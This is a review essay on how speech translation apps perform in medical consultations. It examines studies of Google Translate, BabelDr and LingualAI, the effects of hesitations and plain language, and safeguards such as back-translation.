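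It is therefore hard to say how much the clinicians' way of speaking contributed. Hudelson and Chappuis gave all 14 the same advice, so there was no comparison group, and they don't report how well each clinician followed it. Their conclusion lists full sentences among the conditions that make success more likely, but their description of the smoothest exchanges mentions only short turns and simple language. Hudelson's checklist had no item on full sentences either. The errors that followed hesitant speech give the recommendation some indirect support.

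The study procedures mention this advice only for clinicians, although the patients' speech caused most of the problems. A clinician can prepare a sentence before tapping the microphone, but this is much harder for a patient who is in pain, has never used the app and is trying to describe a symptom for the first time.

### Fourteen passages of real doctors' speech

Feinberg and colleagues tested how well an app translates when doctors don't adapt their speech to it. In their six-language test, described earlier, Google Translate made clinically significant errors in a third of its translations, and the interpreters did so in about one in 20. Google Translate's rate of such errors was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese, the two languages the researchers class as common, and 42.9% for the other four.

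Hesitation alone cannot explain the app's 57% error rate in Burmese. The English was the same for all six languages, with the same "ums" and restarts, yet the app translated 12 of the 14 passages into Spanish and Vietnamese without a clinically significant error. Hesitation may cause more errors in languages the app already translates poorly, but testing that would require a fluent version of each passage, which Feinberg and colleagues did not include.

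Their published counts, each out of 14 passages, are as follows.

| | App: linguistically wrong | App: clinically wrong | Interpreter: linguistically wrong | Interpreter: clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Amharic | 6 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Arabic | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Burmese | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Swahili | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Total (of 84) | 28 | 28 | 17 | 4 |

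The Burmese and Swahili rows look impossible. The clinician reviewed only passages that a researcher had already marked as partly or totally wrong, so no row should have more clinical errors than linguistic ones. But Burmese has eight clinical errors and only four linguistic ones.

Most likely, the columns don't overlap, and "linguistically wrong" means wrong in a way that did not matter clinically. On this reading, no row exceeds the maximum of 14 for either the app or the interpreter. It also fits Feinberg and colleagues' remark that nearly half of all incorrect translations had meaningful implications for care. The share is 32 of 77 (42%) if the columns are separate, but would be 32 of 45 (71%) if the clinical errors were a subset of the linguistic ones. The paper doesn't define the columns, so this is an inference. If it is right, the app got something wrong in 56 of 84 translations and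 the interpreters in 21.

The interpreters' clean record in Spanish and Arabic suggests that translating back into English added few errors in those languages. In Amharic, the interpreter did about as badly as the app, and Feinberg and colleagues can't tell whether the interpreter, the back-translation or the reviewers' judgement was responsible.

### One passage with four hesitations

The longest passage runs to 140 words without a full stop. In it, a doctor goes through the possible causes of a patient's pain, starting with a cyst behind the knee ("it could be ah a cyst"). The doctor then rules out a blood clot, says an infection is unlikely after six months, suggests that swelling might explain a burning feeling, and ends with blood tests and treatment.

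The doctor says "ah" four times, but deleting all four leaves 136 words that are nearly as hard to translate. "You got that study, the DVT" means the patient has had a test for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein. Taken word for word, it could almost mean that the patient has the clot. The doctor then says there are no clots, but an app that divides the speech in the wrong place may translate the two parts separately. Later the doctor begins to explain the pain and starts again halfway: "cause this burning pain usually if you have a burning pain".

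In one back-translation, every "cyst" in the opening lines had become a "swelling". The reviewing clinician judged this harmless because a cyst looks and feels like a swelling. That is fair for the opening lines alone. But the doctor goes on to offer swelling as a separate explanation, so a patient who heard this version might think the doctor had given the same cause twice, and never learn about the cyst. (Feinberg and colleagues don't say whether the app or an interpreter produced it.)

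A plain version might be: "The pain could have several causes. One possible cause is a cyst, a small lump filled with fluid, behind your knee. I will check for a cyst now. Your test showed no blood clots. I don't think you have an infection, because the pain has lasted six months. You say your leg feels swollen. Swelling can cause a burning pain. After the examination we can talk about blood tests and treatment."

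An app would probably translate the new version better, but it would be hard to say why, because several things changed at once. The new version has no fillers or restarts, its sentences are complete, it avoids "DVT" and "edema", and it is half as long. It also repeats "cyst" where a speaker would naturally say "it". Feinberg and colleagues note that translation software of this kind works mainly sentence by sentence and has trouble with pronouns, so short sentences could cause new errors if they rely on "it" and "that".

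Another error in the study is better evidence for using full sentences. A doctor's instruction, "Every morning even if you don't have a headache", came back as "If you don't have a headache every morning". The original has no main verb, so its meaning depends on keeping "even if" attached to "you don't have a headache". The doctor could leave less room for that mistake by saying, "Take the medicine every morning. Take it even when you have no headache."

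Plain words did not always help, however. One doctor explained autoimmune disease as the body attacking itself, but the back-translation referred to "self-prevention" and did not mention disease. The doctor also said "um" and restarted during the explanation, so hesitation may have contributed to the error.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

An investigator read each passage into an iPhone for the app, once for each language, while the interpreters worked from the original recordings. Someone who reads "ah" from a page is not really hesitating, and probably speaks more clearly than a doctor in the middle of an examination, which should have helped the app. But the interpreters could hear which words the doctor had stressed. It is unclear which advantage was greater.

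Both also had to translate long passages and could not ask what the doctor meant, which particularly disadvantages interpreters. The interpreters had qualified through four-week courses in 2024 or 2025, and none held national board certification. More experienced interpreters might have widened the gap.

The coding could have exaggerated the gap between the app and the interpreters. Two researchers first coded the same 20 translations as a check, disagreed on four and settled those with the lead investigator. One then coded the app's translations and the other coded the interpreters'. If the researcher coding the app was stricter, more of its translations would have reached the clinician. The clinician did not know which translations were the app's, but could not assess interpreters' errors that a more lenient coder had not passed on. A difference in strictness could explain part of the gap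 of 28 to 4, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

The published test statistics are also unreliable. McNemar's test, which Feinberg and colleagues used, compares two methods on the same items and counts only the items on which they differ:

$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

Here $b$ is the number of translations in which only the app made a clinically significant error, and $c$ the number in which only the interpreter did. The app made 28 such errors and the interpreters made 4, so $b-c$ is 24. The sum $b+c$ ranges from 24, if the app also failed wherever an interpreter did, to 32, if they never failed on the same passage in the same language. The statistic therefore lies between 18 and 24.

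The results section gives 24.00, but the abstract gives 45.07. The larger figure already appears in the preprint, *There’s not an APP for That* (2026), and seems to have survived there by oversight. It is exactly what the formula gives if one enters 56, the number of app translations without a clinically significant error, for $b$, and 4 for $c$:

$$\frac{(56-4)^2}{56+4}=45.07$$

The correction hardly affects the conclusion, since even 18 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if the 84 pairs were independent.

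But the pairs aren't independent, because each of the 14 passages appears six times. If the app tends to transcribe "DVT" wrongly in English, that one weakness can produce up to six errors. We can therefore learn less from the study about doctors' speech in general than we could from 84 different passages. Its error rates also can't be compared directly with results from scripted consultations, such as those in *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), since a script usually removes most of the hesitation.

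### Fillers and restarts

Feinberg's passages mix every kind of hesitation, but Züfle, Teleki and colleagues separated them in *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation*. They chose 80 stretches of English telephone conversation with many hesitations, took a clean transcript of each, and put the hesitations back by type: fillers such as "uh", discourse markers such as "you know", and restarts, in which the speaker abandons or corrects a phrase. Four language models translated the versions into eight languages.

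Fillers and discourse markers, alone or together, made no measurable difference to an automatic quality score. Every version with restarts scored roughly 3 to 4 points lower, whatever else it contained. This makes sense because a model can skip an "uh", but with a restart it has to work out which words the speaker meant to withdraw. If a doctor says "Take two, no, three tablets", skipping the wrong part changes the dose.

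The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The score compares each translation with its source, and the source was messier in the versions with restarts. Some of the drop may therefore come from how the score handles untidy text rather than from worse translations. The models also translated written text, so the experiment did not test speech recognition, where a filler could still do harm if the software mistook it for a word.

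Speech recognition software does not reliably remove hesitations before translation, at least in Indian languages. Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (*Mind the Pause*, 2026) ran two strong recognition systems on podcasts and interviews in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and found at least one hesitation in about 30% of the transcribed sentences. They had two language models translate 100 real transcribed sentences, both as spoken and in a fluent version. Translations of the fluent versions scored 2.0 to 4.7 BLEU points higher, depending on the model and the languages.

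This comparison is closer to what an app must handle, but both models were small, with about three billion parameters, and a current commercial system may do better. BLEU scores can also fall because of a leftover filler that would not mislead anyone. Kumar and colleagues did not separate fillers from restarts, so their result is compatible with the finding that restarts cause most of the loss in translation quality.

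This suggests that clinicians can worry less about the occasional "um" and more about finishing their sentences. Having to tap a microphone gives them a moment to plan what to say. If a sentence goes wrong halfway, stopping and recording it again is probably safer than correcting it while speaking.

### Simpler words and shorter sentences

In *Machine or Human*, Chen, Acosta and Barry (2017) tested the voice app iTranslate on three spoken sentences from a diabetes leaflet, in Spanish and Chinese. The app did well on simple sentences and seemed to make more errors as they became more complicated. However, three sentences is a very small sample, and the software is almost a decade old.

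More recent medical studies have mixed results. *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used two invented written summaries. One was a simple summary for a patient, describing dementia and a recent urinary infection. The other was a letter between clinicians about advanced leukaemia and was full of jargon and abbreviations. Six tools translated both into Arabic and Chinese, and five translated them into Vietnamese. Chinese scores were much lower for the letter. For example, the BLEU score of Google's Gemma model fell from 0.52 to 0.25. Most Vietnamese scores fell slightly.

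Arabic translations, by contrast, often scored higher on the complex letter. BLEU rose for three of the six tools, and METEOR, a score that gives some credit for synonyms, rose for all six. Li and colleagues suggest that longer sentences with more context help software choose between the many possible forms of an Arabic word. If so, cutting speech into very short turns could sometimes make Arabic translations worse.

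The way the reference translations were made may also explain the Arabic result. The scores measure similarity to a professional translation, and the Arabic translators had started from a draft made with AI tools. If they changed less of the draft in the technical letter, software would match their translation more closely there, whether or not its own translation was better. Google Translate's METEOR score rose most, from 0.34 to 0.50, as one would expect if the draft had come from Google, but Li and colleagues do not name the tool. They also had no human experts check the software's translations. Since the two summaries are about different patients with different illnesses, the study can't isolate the effect of simple language in any of the three languages.

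In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) had professional medical translators rate translations of four written instructions for patients leaving an emergency department. The instructions ranged from a US sixth-grade to ninth-grade reading level, and the ratings did not differ significantly between levels. This is weak evidence that plain language doesn't help, because there were only four texts and none was very difficult. The translators' comments do support the usual advice to avoid abbreviations. They considered some translations potentially harmful because the tools had mistranslated abbreviations or left them unexplained. A doctor can avoid that risk by saying "blood clot" instead of "DVT".

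The best controlled test comes from outside medicine. In *Automatic Input Rewriting Improves Translation with Large Language Models*, Ki and Carpuat (2025) had language models rewrite the same English texts in various ways before translation. Of the general rewriting styles they tried, simplification worked best. With the best simplifying model, a combined quality score rose from 0.898 to 0.907 for German, from 0.868 to 0.891 for Russian and from 0.794 to 0.802 for Chinese.

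These gains are small, and the rewritten texts that were easier to translate tended to keep less of the original meaning. People compared 30 of the simplified texts with their originals, and in eight of the 90 ratings they thought the simplified text captured the meaning only partly or not at all. Raters also compared 20 pairs of translations in each language. For German and Chinese, they thought the translations of the simplified texts were more fluent and more faithful, but for Russian they preferred the translations of the originals.

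Simplifying selectively helped. Ki and Carpuat used a simplified version only if a quality score predicted a better translation. They kept the original for 22 to 30% of the texts in the three main languages, which suggests that rewording every sentence is unnecessary and may sometimes make the translation worse.

Doctors who simplify their own speech have an advantage over the rewriting model, because they know what they meant and can see which details matter for this patient. Under time pressure, though, they may drop a qualification such as "unless you feel dizzy", and even a perfect translation could then be unsafe.

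### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Restarts lower automatic scores when software translates text, and simplifying written English tends to raise those scores a little. Both effects plausibly carry over to an app in a consultation, where the effect of restarts could be larger because they may also disrupt speech recognition. But these studies do not show how many clinically significant errors plain, complete sentences would prevent.

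One experiment could start from real passages of doctors' and patients' speech and change one thing at a time. Separate versions would remove the fillers, turn each restart into a complete sentence, replace the jargon, or break the passage into short turns. The original speaker would confirm that the meaning had not changed and then record every version. The app and the interpreters would translate the same recordings, and assessors who did not know which version they were judging would count the clinically significant errors.

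Such a study would need to be much larger than Feinberg's. Suppose that complete sentences halved the app's error rate, from 33% to 17%. A study with a separate set of passages for each way of speaking would need about 105 passages per set to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same passages in both versions would probably reduce that number, but 14 would still be too few.

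Even a clear result from recordings would not show that clinicians can speak this way when they are running late. Testing that would require a trial that randomly assigns some clinicians to receive the advice and a short practice session, and others to learn only how to operate the app. An independent interpreter could then ask patients what they had understood and what they planned to do next. The trial should also record how long the consultations take and how much patients say, because patients who are trying to speak in short, complete sentences may leave out minor symptoms to save effort.

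## BabelDr: matching the doctor's speech to sentences translated in advance

Plain speech may make translation errors less likely, but a doctor who doesn't know the patient's language still can't tell when one has happened. BabelDr, built by Geneva University Hospitals and the University of Geneva's translation faculty, largely avoids this problem for what the doctor says. People translated all of its sentences in advance, and the system uses the doctor's speech only to find the right one.

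Fixed-phrase translators existed before BabelDr. With older ones, such as MediBabble, the doctor had to find each sentence through menus or a keyword search.

### One question about fever

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a Spanish-speaking patient has a fever. She first selects the main complaint, the patient's language and the patient's sex, which can affect the wording of the translation. Then, in an example from BabelDr's poster, she asks in French, "Êtes-vous fiévreux ?" ("Are you feverish?"). Speech recognition turns this into text, and the software finds the closest stored sentence, "Avez-vous de la fièvre ?" ("Do you have a fever?"), and shows it on the screen.

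The patient hears nothing until the doctor clicks on the sentence. He then sees and hears "¿Tiene fiebre?" and can nod or shake his head. If the sentence is wrong, the doctor rephrases the question or searches the list.

The developers wrote rules that link many ways of asking a question to one stored sentence. Spechbach, Gerlach and colleagues (2019), in *A Speech-Enabled Fixed-Phrase Translator for Emergency Settings*, count about 2,500 patterns with interchangeable parts, such as "Is it a … pain?", where the gap can hold "dull" or "severe". Together, these patterns covered more than a billion variations. If the doctor's words match no pattern exactly, the software uses a looser comparison.

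This design could have prevented the ibuprofen error if the stored sentences had included a suitable one. If speech recognition had turned "can't" into "can", the doctor would have seen the wrong sentence in her own language before the patient heard it. Once she approves a sentence, machine translation can't change its meaning, because the patient receives the version a translator wrote for it.

The check still depends on the doctor's attention. In the 2019 study, at least one doctor who asked "Could you be pregnant?" rejected "Are you pregnant?" as a match. That was sensible, since a woman who doesn't know she is pregnant would answer the two questions differently. But a doctor who asked about any unusual vaginal discharge accepted a sentence about white discharge. A patient with a yellow discharge might truthfully say no, and the doctor would wrongly rule out the symptom.

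### What a limited stock costs

Because BabelDr relies on checked translations, doctors often can't ask what they want to. In an early test, *BabelDr vs Google Translate*, Bouillon, Gerlach and colleagues (2017) found that doctors sent 70% of their attempts with BabelDr on to the patient, compared with 93% with Google Translate. In about two thirds of the failed attempts, the doctor or student had said something the software did not cover, such as an open question ("What is your problem?") or a wording that the rules did not include. The software also handled hesitations badly, so doctors still had to speak in clean sentences.

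The original version restricted patients more than doctors. Patients could answer only by nodding, pointing or writing something down, so doctors had to limit themselves almost entirely to yes-or-no questions. Doctors told Bouillon and colleagues that they found it difficult to take a history this way. Patients also have no easy way to mention something the doctor doesn't ask about, such as a fall that started their pain.

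### Diagnosis as the test

The developers judged BabelDr partly by whether doctors who used it reached the right diagnosis. These diagnoses can be checked against a known correct answer, unlike clinicians' own reports of whether they achieved their goals.

In December 2017, Spechbach and colleagues had 12 French-speaking doctors each interview two Arabic-speaking standardised patients, using only BabelDr to communicate. Each patient had learned a list of symptoms and gave every doctor the same answers. Both complained of lower back pain. The man simulated renal colic, the pain typical of a kidney stone, and the woman simulated cystitis, a bladder infection.

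All 24 interviews led to the right diagnosis. The median time was just under 14 minutes for cystitis and just under 17 for renal colic. In four of the renal colic interviews the doctor also listed other possibilities, and one doctor listed three.

The title calls this a crossover study, which usually means that each participant tries two treatments in turn. Here only the order of the patients varied, and everyone used BabelDr both times, so the study can't show that another tool would have done worse. A perfect score from 24 interviews also doesn't rule out occasional failures, because doctors who missed the diagnosis 12% of the time would still get all 24 right about one time in 20. The task was also fairly easy. Both diagnoses are among the hospital's ten most common, the doctors knew the main complaint beforehand, and the patients were master's students who had no trouble understanding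 the translations.

The earlier test against Google Translate shows that diagnostic accuracy can be a poor measure of translation quality. Five doctors and four medical students each diagnosed one case of appendicitis and one of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), using BabelDr for one and Google Translate for the other. Raters judged 93% of the doctors' BabelDr translations correct, but only 38% of their Google translations. Four of the five doctors still reached the right diagnosis with Google Translate. An experienced doctor can probably recognise appendicitis from a few clear answers and a patient who points to where it hurts.

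The four students had less experience. Three of them were right with BabelDr and one with Google Translate. Of all nine participants, eight were right with BabelDr and five with Google Translate, a difference that could easily be due to chance (exact McNemar test, p ≥ 0.25). The difference in translation quality is much too large to be due to chance, but it applies to Google Translate as it was in 2017.

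### Speaking instead of searching

A separate study, *Can Speech-Enabled Phraselators Improve Healthcare Accessibility?* (Boujon, Bouillon and colleagues, 2018), compared BabelDr with MediBabble, a conventional fixed-phrase translator. Ten medical students received lists of facts to find out from a Spanish-speaking standardised patient, such as whether she had a fever. Each student used each system twice.

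| | BabelDr | MediBabble |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers found | 198 of 200 | 195 of 200 |
| Seconds per question, first use | 20 | 30 |
| Seconds per question, second use | 19 | 37 |
| Clicks per question, first use | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Clicks per question, second use | 3.3 | 6.3 |

Speech therefore made the questions quicker to ask but made little difference to the answers. In a later analysis, the average saving was 11 seconds per question, or nearly four minutes over 20 questions. The hardware may explain some of this saving, since the students used BabelDr on a laptop and MediBabble on a tablet. They also knew in advance what they had to find out, so the study measured how fast they could find a sentence rather than how well they could work out what to ask. Even with speech, they did not feel they could ask questions naturally.

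The doctors in the 2019 study were more positive. They filled in a questionnaire after each interview, and all of them agreed that BabelDr had helped them reach a conclusion. None disagreed that they could use it in daily practice. But in nine of the 24 questionnaires the doctor reported feeling constrained, and in five the doctor had been unable to ask everything they wanted to. A doctor can evidently reach the right diagnosis without asking every question they wanted to, but with a less typical patient an unasked question might have mattered.

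### Real patients in the emergency unit

*User Satisfaction with a Speech-Enabled Translator in Emergency Settings* (Janakiram, Gerlach and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of BabelDr with 22 patients in the hospital's outpatient emergency unit between January and August 2019. Nine spoke Spanish, six Farsi, four Arabic, two Tigrinya and one Albanian. The team's later French-language article, *J'ai de la peine à communiquer avec mon patient aux urgences* (Janakiram, Bouillon and colleagues, 2021), gives preliminary results for 30 patients.

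| | 22 patients | 30 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients satisfied overall | over 85% | 90% |
| Doctors satisfied overall | over 85% | 87% |
| Patients who felt able to explain why they had come | 68.2% | 90% |
| Doctors who understood the patient's problem | 90.1% | 93.3% |
| Patients who felt no need for an interpreter | not given | 40% |
| Doctors who did without an interpreter | not given | 80% |

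The third row can't show an improvement over time. If 15 of the first 22 patients (68.2%) felt able to explain themselves, the total would be only 23 of 30 (77%) even if all eight remaining patients had said yes. The difference is probably due to wording. The first report covers whether patients could explain their reason "completely", and the second only whether they felt they had got it across. The stricter wording seems more informative, and by that measure about a third of patients did not feel they had fully explained why they had come, while nine in ten doctors thought they had understood.

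The patients' answers about interpreters are another reason for caution about the high satisfaction. Eighteen of the 30 patients did not say that they could manage without an interpreter, but at most six consultations involved one. So at least 12 patients who may have wanted an interpreter did not get one, and most of them must still have said they were satisfied. As with Microsoft Translator in the same hospitals, satisfied patients may only have found the tool better than nothing.

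The doctors' 87% is not directly comparable with the 53.8% of clinicians who were satisfied after using Microsoft Translator, because the BabelDr study excluded patients who could not read and covered only languages for which the team had prepared translations. The developers also evaluated their own tool, as they did in all the studies described here. Some patients misunderstood even correct translations because of dialect, limited literacy or the quality of the synthetic voice.

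### Pictures, telephone interpreters and a change of direction

The team built a version in which patients answer by tapping pictures, so that they can say more. *Enhancing Speech Translation in Medical Emergencies with Pictographs* (2023) describes about 395 pictures, linked to the questions they might answer. The question "Can you show me why you have come here?", for example, brings up pictures of problems such as a headache or a sore throat. This allowed doctors to ask open questions, and most people who tried both versions preferred the one with pictures. But pictures can be misread, and many people shown the symbol for chest pain, which uses a red lightning bolt, thought it meant electricity in the chest.

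Even with the pictures, participants were less satisfied with BabelDr than with a telephone interpreter. In March 2022, de Graaf, Bouillon and Spechbach (2023), in *Communicating in Emergency Settings*, had eight doctors and eight English-speaking standardised patients role-play one consultation with BabelDr and one with a telephone interpreter. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction was 3.26 for BabelDr and 3.87 for the interpreters. These averages include a rating for confidentiality, on which both scored about 4.5. Without that rating, the gap is wider, with averages of 2.85 for BabelDr and 3.69 for the interpreters. The main complaint about BabelDr was still that people could not ask and answer freely. Some participants did not trust the interpreters' translations.

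In 2021 any employee of the hospitals could use BabelDr, which then held about 11,000 sentences in six languages. Its development has since slowed. Medical students in Lausanne (Corthay, de Rham and colleagues) interviewed BabelDr's founder, among others, for their June 2026 project, *BabelDr et patients allophones*. They report that the tool has been unable to compete with the large AI systems since 2024, and that its team has turned to patients those systems serve less well, such as people who are hard of hearing, confused or intellectually disabled. The team's recent papers fit this account. For example, *A Concept Based Approach for Translation of Medical Dialogues into Pictographs* (Gerlach, Bouillon and colleagues, 2024) describes software that turns a doctor's spoken French into pictures.

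### Checks for free translation

Doctors who have switched to free translation no longer have the approved sentence to rely on. As with the ibuprofen warning, they can still use an on-screen transcript to catch speech recognition errors, but not mistranslations.

Back-translation checks both stages. If the app translates its Spanish output back into English, a wrong transcript will usually produce a wrong English sentence, and so will many wrong translations. But back-translation can also hide an error. Suppose an app translates "Are you feeling blue?" word for word as "¿Se siente azul?". It may then translate this back into the original English question, although the patient has heard a question about a colour. Back-translation can also add an error of its own and make a good translation look bad.

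A third option is quality estimation, in which software scores how well a translation matches its source without a reference translation. In a cascade, however, the source is usually the transcript. "Puede tomar ibuprofeno" is an excellent translation of "You can take ibuprofen", so the software would give the dangerous sentence a high score.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested the last two checks on written text. They took 28 sentences from instructions for patients leaving an emergency department and translated them into Chinese with Google Translate. Sixty-five doctors who knew no Chinese decided whether they would give each translation to a patient, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this first without help, and then 35 of them saw back-translations and 30 saw a quality label, such as "retains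 most of the meaning". Three bilingual doctors had already judged which translations were adequate and how much harm each might do.

The main score rewards being right and penalises being confidently wrong:

$$\text{score}=\frac{100}{28}\sum_{s=1}^{28}\pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

Here $c_s$ is the doctor's confidence about sentence $s$, with a plus sign for a correct decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. The factor of 100 is not in the published formula, but the published averages imply it. Doctors with quality labels improved from 11.2 to 19.6, while those with back-translations barely changed, from 7.9 to 8.6. Both results are low on a scale that runs to 100, though Mehandru and colleagues deliberately included many error-prone sentences.

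Doctors judged the dangerous errors much more accurately with back-translation than with the quality label. For a mistranslated instruction about two antibiotics, 94% of the doctors who saw the back-translation decided correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw the label. For a sentence about draining a knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. The labels were partly to blame. Of nine translations that posed at least a moderate risk, the software had labelled two as consistent with the source. Back-translation still did worse overall because doctors who saw it were worse at judging the good translations.

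Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the two methods complement each other. For a conversation, though, their results favour back-translation more than the main score suggests, because that score treats withholding a good translation as just as bad as passing on a dangerous one. In a consultation, a false alarm usually means only that the speaker has to rephrase a sentence, while a missed error could harm the patient. False alarms could still do harm if they became so frequent that doctors stopped reading the back-translations.

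Back-translation did not always lead doctors to the right decision either. For an instruction to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, only 31% of the doctors who saw a back-translation decided correctly, and 23% of those who saw a quality label. Newer software may produce better labels, since the model behind these dates from 2021. The doctors were also reading single sentences with no patient present, and were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the text with the patient. A doctor in the middle of an examination may read less carefully.

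A doctor who can't check every sentence could use back-translation only where an error would be most harmful, such as in sentences about doses, allergies and warnings. The patient's speech is harder to check because the doctor can't tell whether the English on the screen matches what the patient said. The patient would have to read or hear a back-translation in their own language and confirm it. That takes time, and patients who can't read couldn't use a written version.

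## LingualAI: a blinded comparison with certified interpreters

In *Evaluation of Commercially Available Machine Interpretation Applications for Simple Clinical Communication*, Lee, Khoong and colleagues (2023) tested three commercial apps on short, simple phrases in Spanish and Mandarin, and all three fell short of professional interpreters. In May 2026, Singh and colleagues published a similar test of their app, LingualAI, from the University of Texas health science centre in Houston. It did well enough on 3 of 12 measures, including how faithfully it conveyed meaning, but clinicians had much less confidence in it than in the interpreters.

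### How the comparison worked

LingualAI is a cascade with an added correction step. After speech recognition, the software corrects the transcript using the earlier conversation and a list of medical terms, then translates the text and speaks the result. The translation model was GPT-4o-mini, according to the study supplement *Translation Latency and Estimated cost per 10-minute conversation*. This small OpenAI model is old by late 2026.

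The researchers wrote three conversations between an English-speaking doctor and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 18 lines for the doctors and 15 for the patients. They describe all three as ear, nose and throat consultations, but in the scripts (*Scenarios 1-3 used for validation of LingualAI*) only the first, a check-up after sinus surgery, really fits that description. In the second, the doctor mostly discusses blood pressure and diabetes medicines, and in the third, the patient has come to an emergency room with chest pain.

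Two pairs of native speakers acted out each script, so there were two recordings of every line. LingualAI translated both, and two certified medical interpreters each made their own translation. Nine bilingual clinicians rated the translations, though not all rated every script. For each line they heard the original, then one translation by the app and one by an interpreter, without being told which was which. They scored both translations from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities.

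### The non-inferiority test

A small study can easily miss a real difference between an app and an interpreter, so finding no significant difference does not show that they are equally good. In a non-inferiority test, the researchers decide in advance how large a shortfall they would accept, and the app passes only if the data make a larger one unlikely. Singh and colleagues set this margin at 0.30 points, partly because bilingual clinicians agreed that a drop of that size would begin to affect their confidence.

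Eight clinicians rated the first script, seven the second and four the third, which makes 19 sets of ratings. Splitting each set into doctors' and patients' lines gave 38 pairs of average scores. For each quality, the test takes the average difference $\bar d$ (interpreter minus app) and calculates an upper limit,

$$U=\bar d+1.69\times SE,$$

where $SE$ is the standard error, a measure of how uncertain the average is. The factor 1.69 is the one for a one-sided 95% limit with 38 pairs. The app passes if $U$ is below 0.30. The published results imply standard errors of about 0.060 for meaning and 0.077 for grammar:

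$$U_{\text{meaning}}=0.125+1.69\times 0.060\approx 0.23$$

$$U_{\text{grammar}}=0.206+1.69\times 0.077\approx 0.34$$

Meaning therefore passes. Grammar fails, even though its average shortfall of 0.21 is below the margin, because the true shortfall could plausibly be as large as 0.34. This failure does not prove that the app's grammar was unacceptable, since grammar would also have passed with nearly twice as many pairs and the same average and spread.

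| Quality | Average shortfall of the app | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Passed |
| Meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Passed |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Passed |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | Failed |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | Failed |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | Failed |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | Failed |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | Failed |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | Failed |
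| Prosody | 0.59 | 0.81 | Failed |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | Failed |
| Fluency | 1.13 | 1.49 | Failed |

For fluency, prosody, overall quality and clinical confidence, the lower limits are also above 0.30, so the app was worse by more than the margin. For the other five failures, the true shortfall could be above or below 0.30.

A pass also does not mean that the app was as good as the interpreters. Singh and colleagues write of "semantic equivalence", but in their conventional tests the interpreters were significantly better at conveying meaning (p = 0.024) and at completeness (p = 0.022). The app was probably a little worse on both, but by less than the margin.

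Some of the results depend on choices in the analysis. Vocabulary fails the main test with a limit of 0.32, but passes with a limit of 0.29 in a second model, which allows for some lines being harder than others. When the researchers tightened the margin to 0.20 and used only the first two scripts, only terminology passed. In another supplement, *A-priori power calculation*, they planned for a 2.5% risk of passing an app whose true shortfall was 0.30, whereas the published limits allow 5%. All three qualities that passed the main test would also have passed at 2.5%.

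The primary outcomes also changed. In the preprint, Singh and colleagues had only two, meaning and terminology, and the app passed both. The published abstract adds a third, clarity, which the app failed. This change made the app look worse, whereas researchers who change their primary outcomes usually do so to make a result look better.

### How a reversed instruction could pass

The margin applies to an average, so an app can pass despite a dangerous error. At the end of the first script, the doctor tells the patient to call right away in case of severe pain, bleeding or fever. Suppose the app had told the patient there was no need to call, and all eight raters had given that line 1 for meaning instead of 5. If the app had matched the interpreters on every other line, its average shortfall would have been 0.14 and the upper limit 0.22. It would have passed, with almost the same figures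 as LingualAI actually got.

There is no sign that LingualAI made such an error. Singh and colleagues reviewed the recordings and the raters' comments, and concluded that most of the remaining problems came from delivery rather than meaning. But they did not publish a count of clinically significant errors, and the averages cannot rule one out. In *Stratified Results for Clinician and Patient Statements*, the lowest average any rater gave the app for meaning across the doctor's six lines in a script is 4.0. Five perfect scores and a single 1 would average higher, at 4.3.

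Lee and colleagues avoided some of this problem by counting acceptable translations. Their assessors scored each translation for accuracy, fluency, meaning and clinical risk, and it needed at least 16 of the 20 points to be acceptable. Google Translate's median score from English into Spanish was 19, one point below the interpreters', but 16% of its translations were unacceptable, compared with none of theirs. The upper end of the interval around that figure was 23%, and the margin was 15 percentage points, so Google Translate failed. That margin was generous, since an app could pass while mistranslating one phrase in ten.

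### Patients' lines

All three apps in Lee's study were much worse at translating what patients said than what clinicians said. Between 62% and 84% of their translations from English were acceptable, but only 36% to 41% of their translations into English were. One error turned a patient's question, "Why does that machine keep beeping?", into the statement "Because that machine keeps making noise". In Spanish, "por qué" (why) and "porque" (because) sound almost alike, and a human listener uses intonation and context to tell them apart.

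LingualAI did far better than that with Spanish, averaging 4.68 out of 5 for the meaning of patients' lines. In Lee's recordings, made in February 2021, at most about half of the Spanish phrases scored 4 or more for meaning. The scripts and raters were different, but such a large gap probably reflects real progress.

LingualAI still had more trouble with patients' lines, where its shortfall for meaning was 0.19, compared with 0.06 on doctors' lines. Singh and colleagues describe the app as non-inferior for meaning in both directions, but for patients' lines their supplement reports only that the difference was not significant (p = 0.07), which does not establish non-inferiority. The published averages and test statistics imply separate upper limits on the shortfall of about 0.19 for doctors' lines and 0.35 for patients' lines, so patients' lines would have failed the non-inferiority test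 on their own.

This may be only because there were half as many scores. Still, it means the good result for meaning rests mainly on the doctors' speech, whereas in Geneva the patients' speech caused most of the problems.

### Does low confidence reflect risk or the voice?

On the form *Rating Instrument*, the raters indicated how confident they would feel relying on the translation in a real clinical interaction. Their answers seem to have followed the voice more closely than the content. The app's shortfall was 0.61 in confidence, 0.59 in prosody and 0.13 in meaning.

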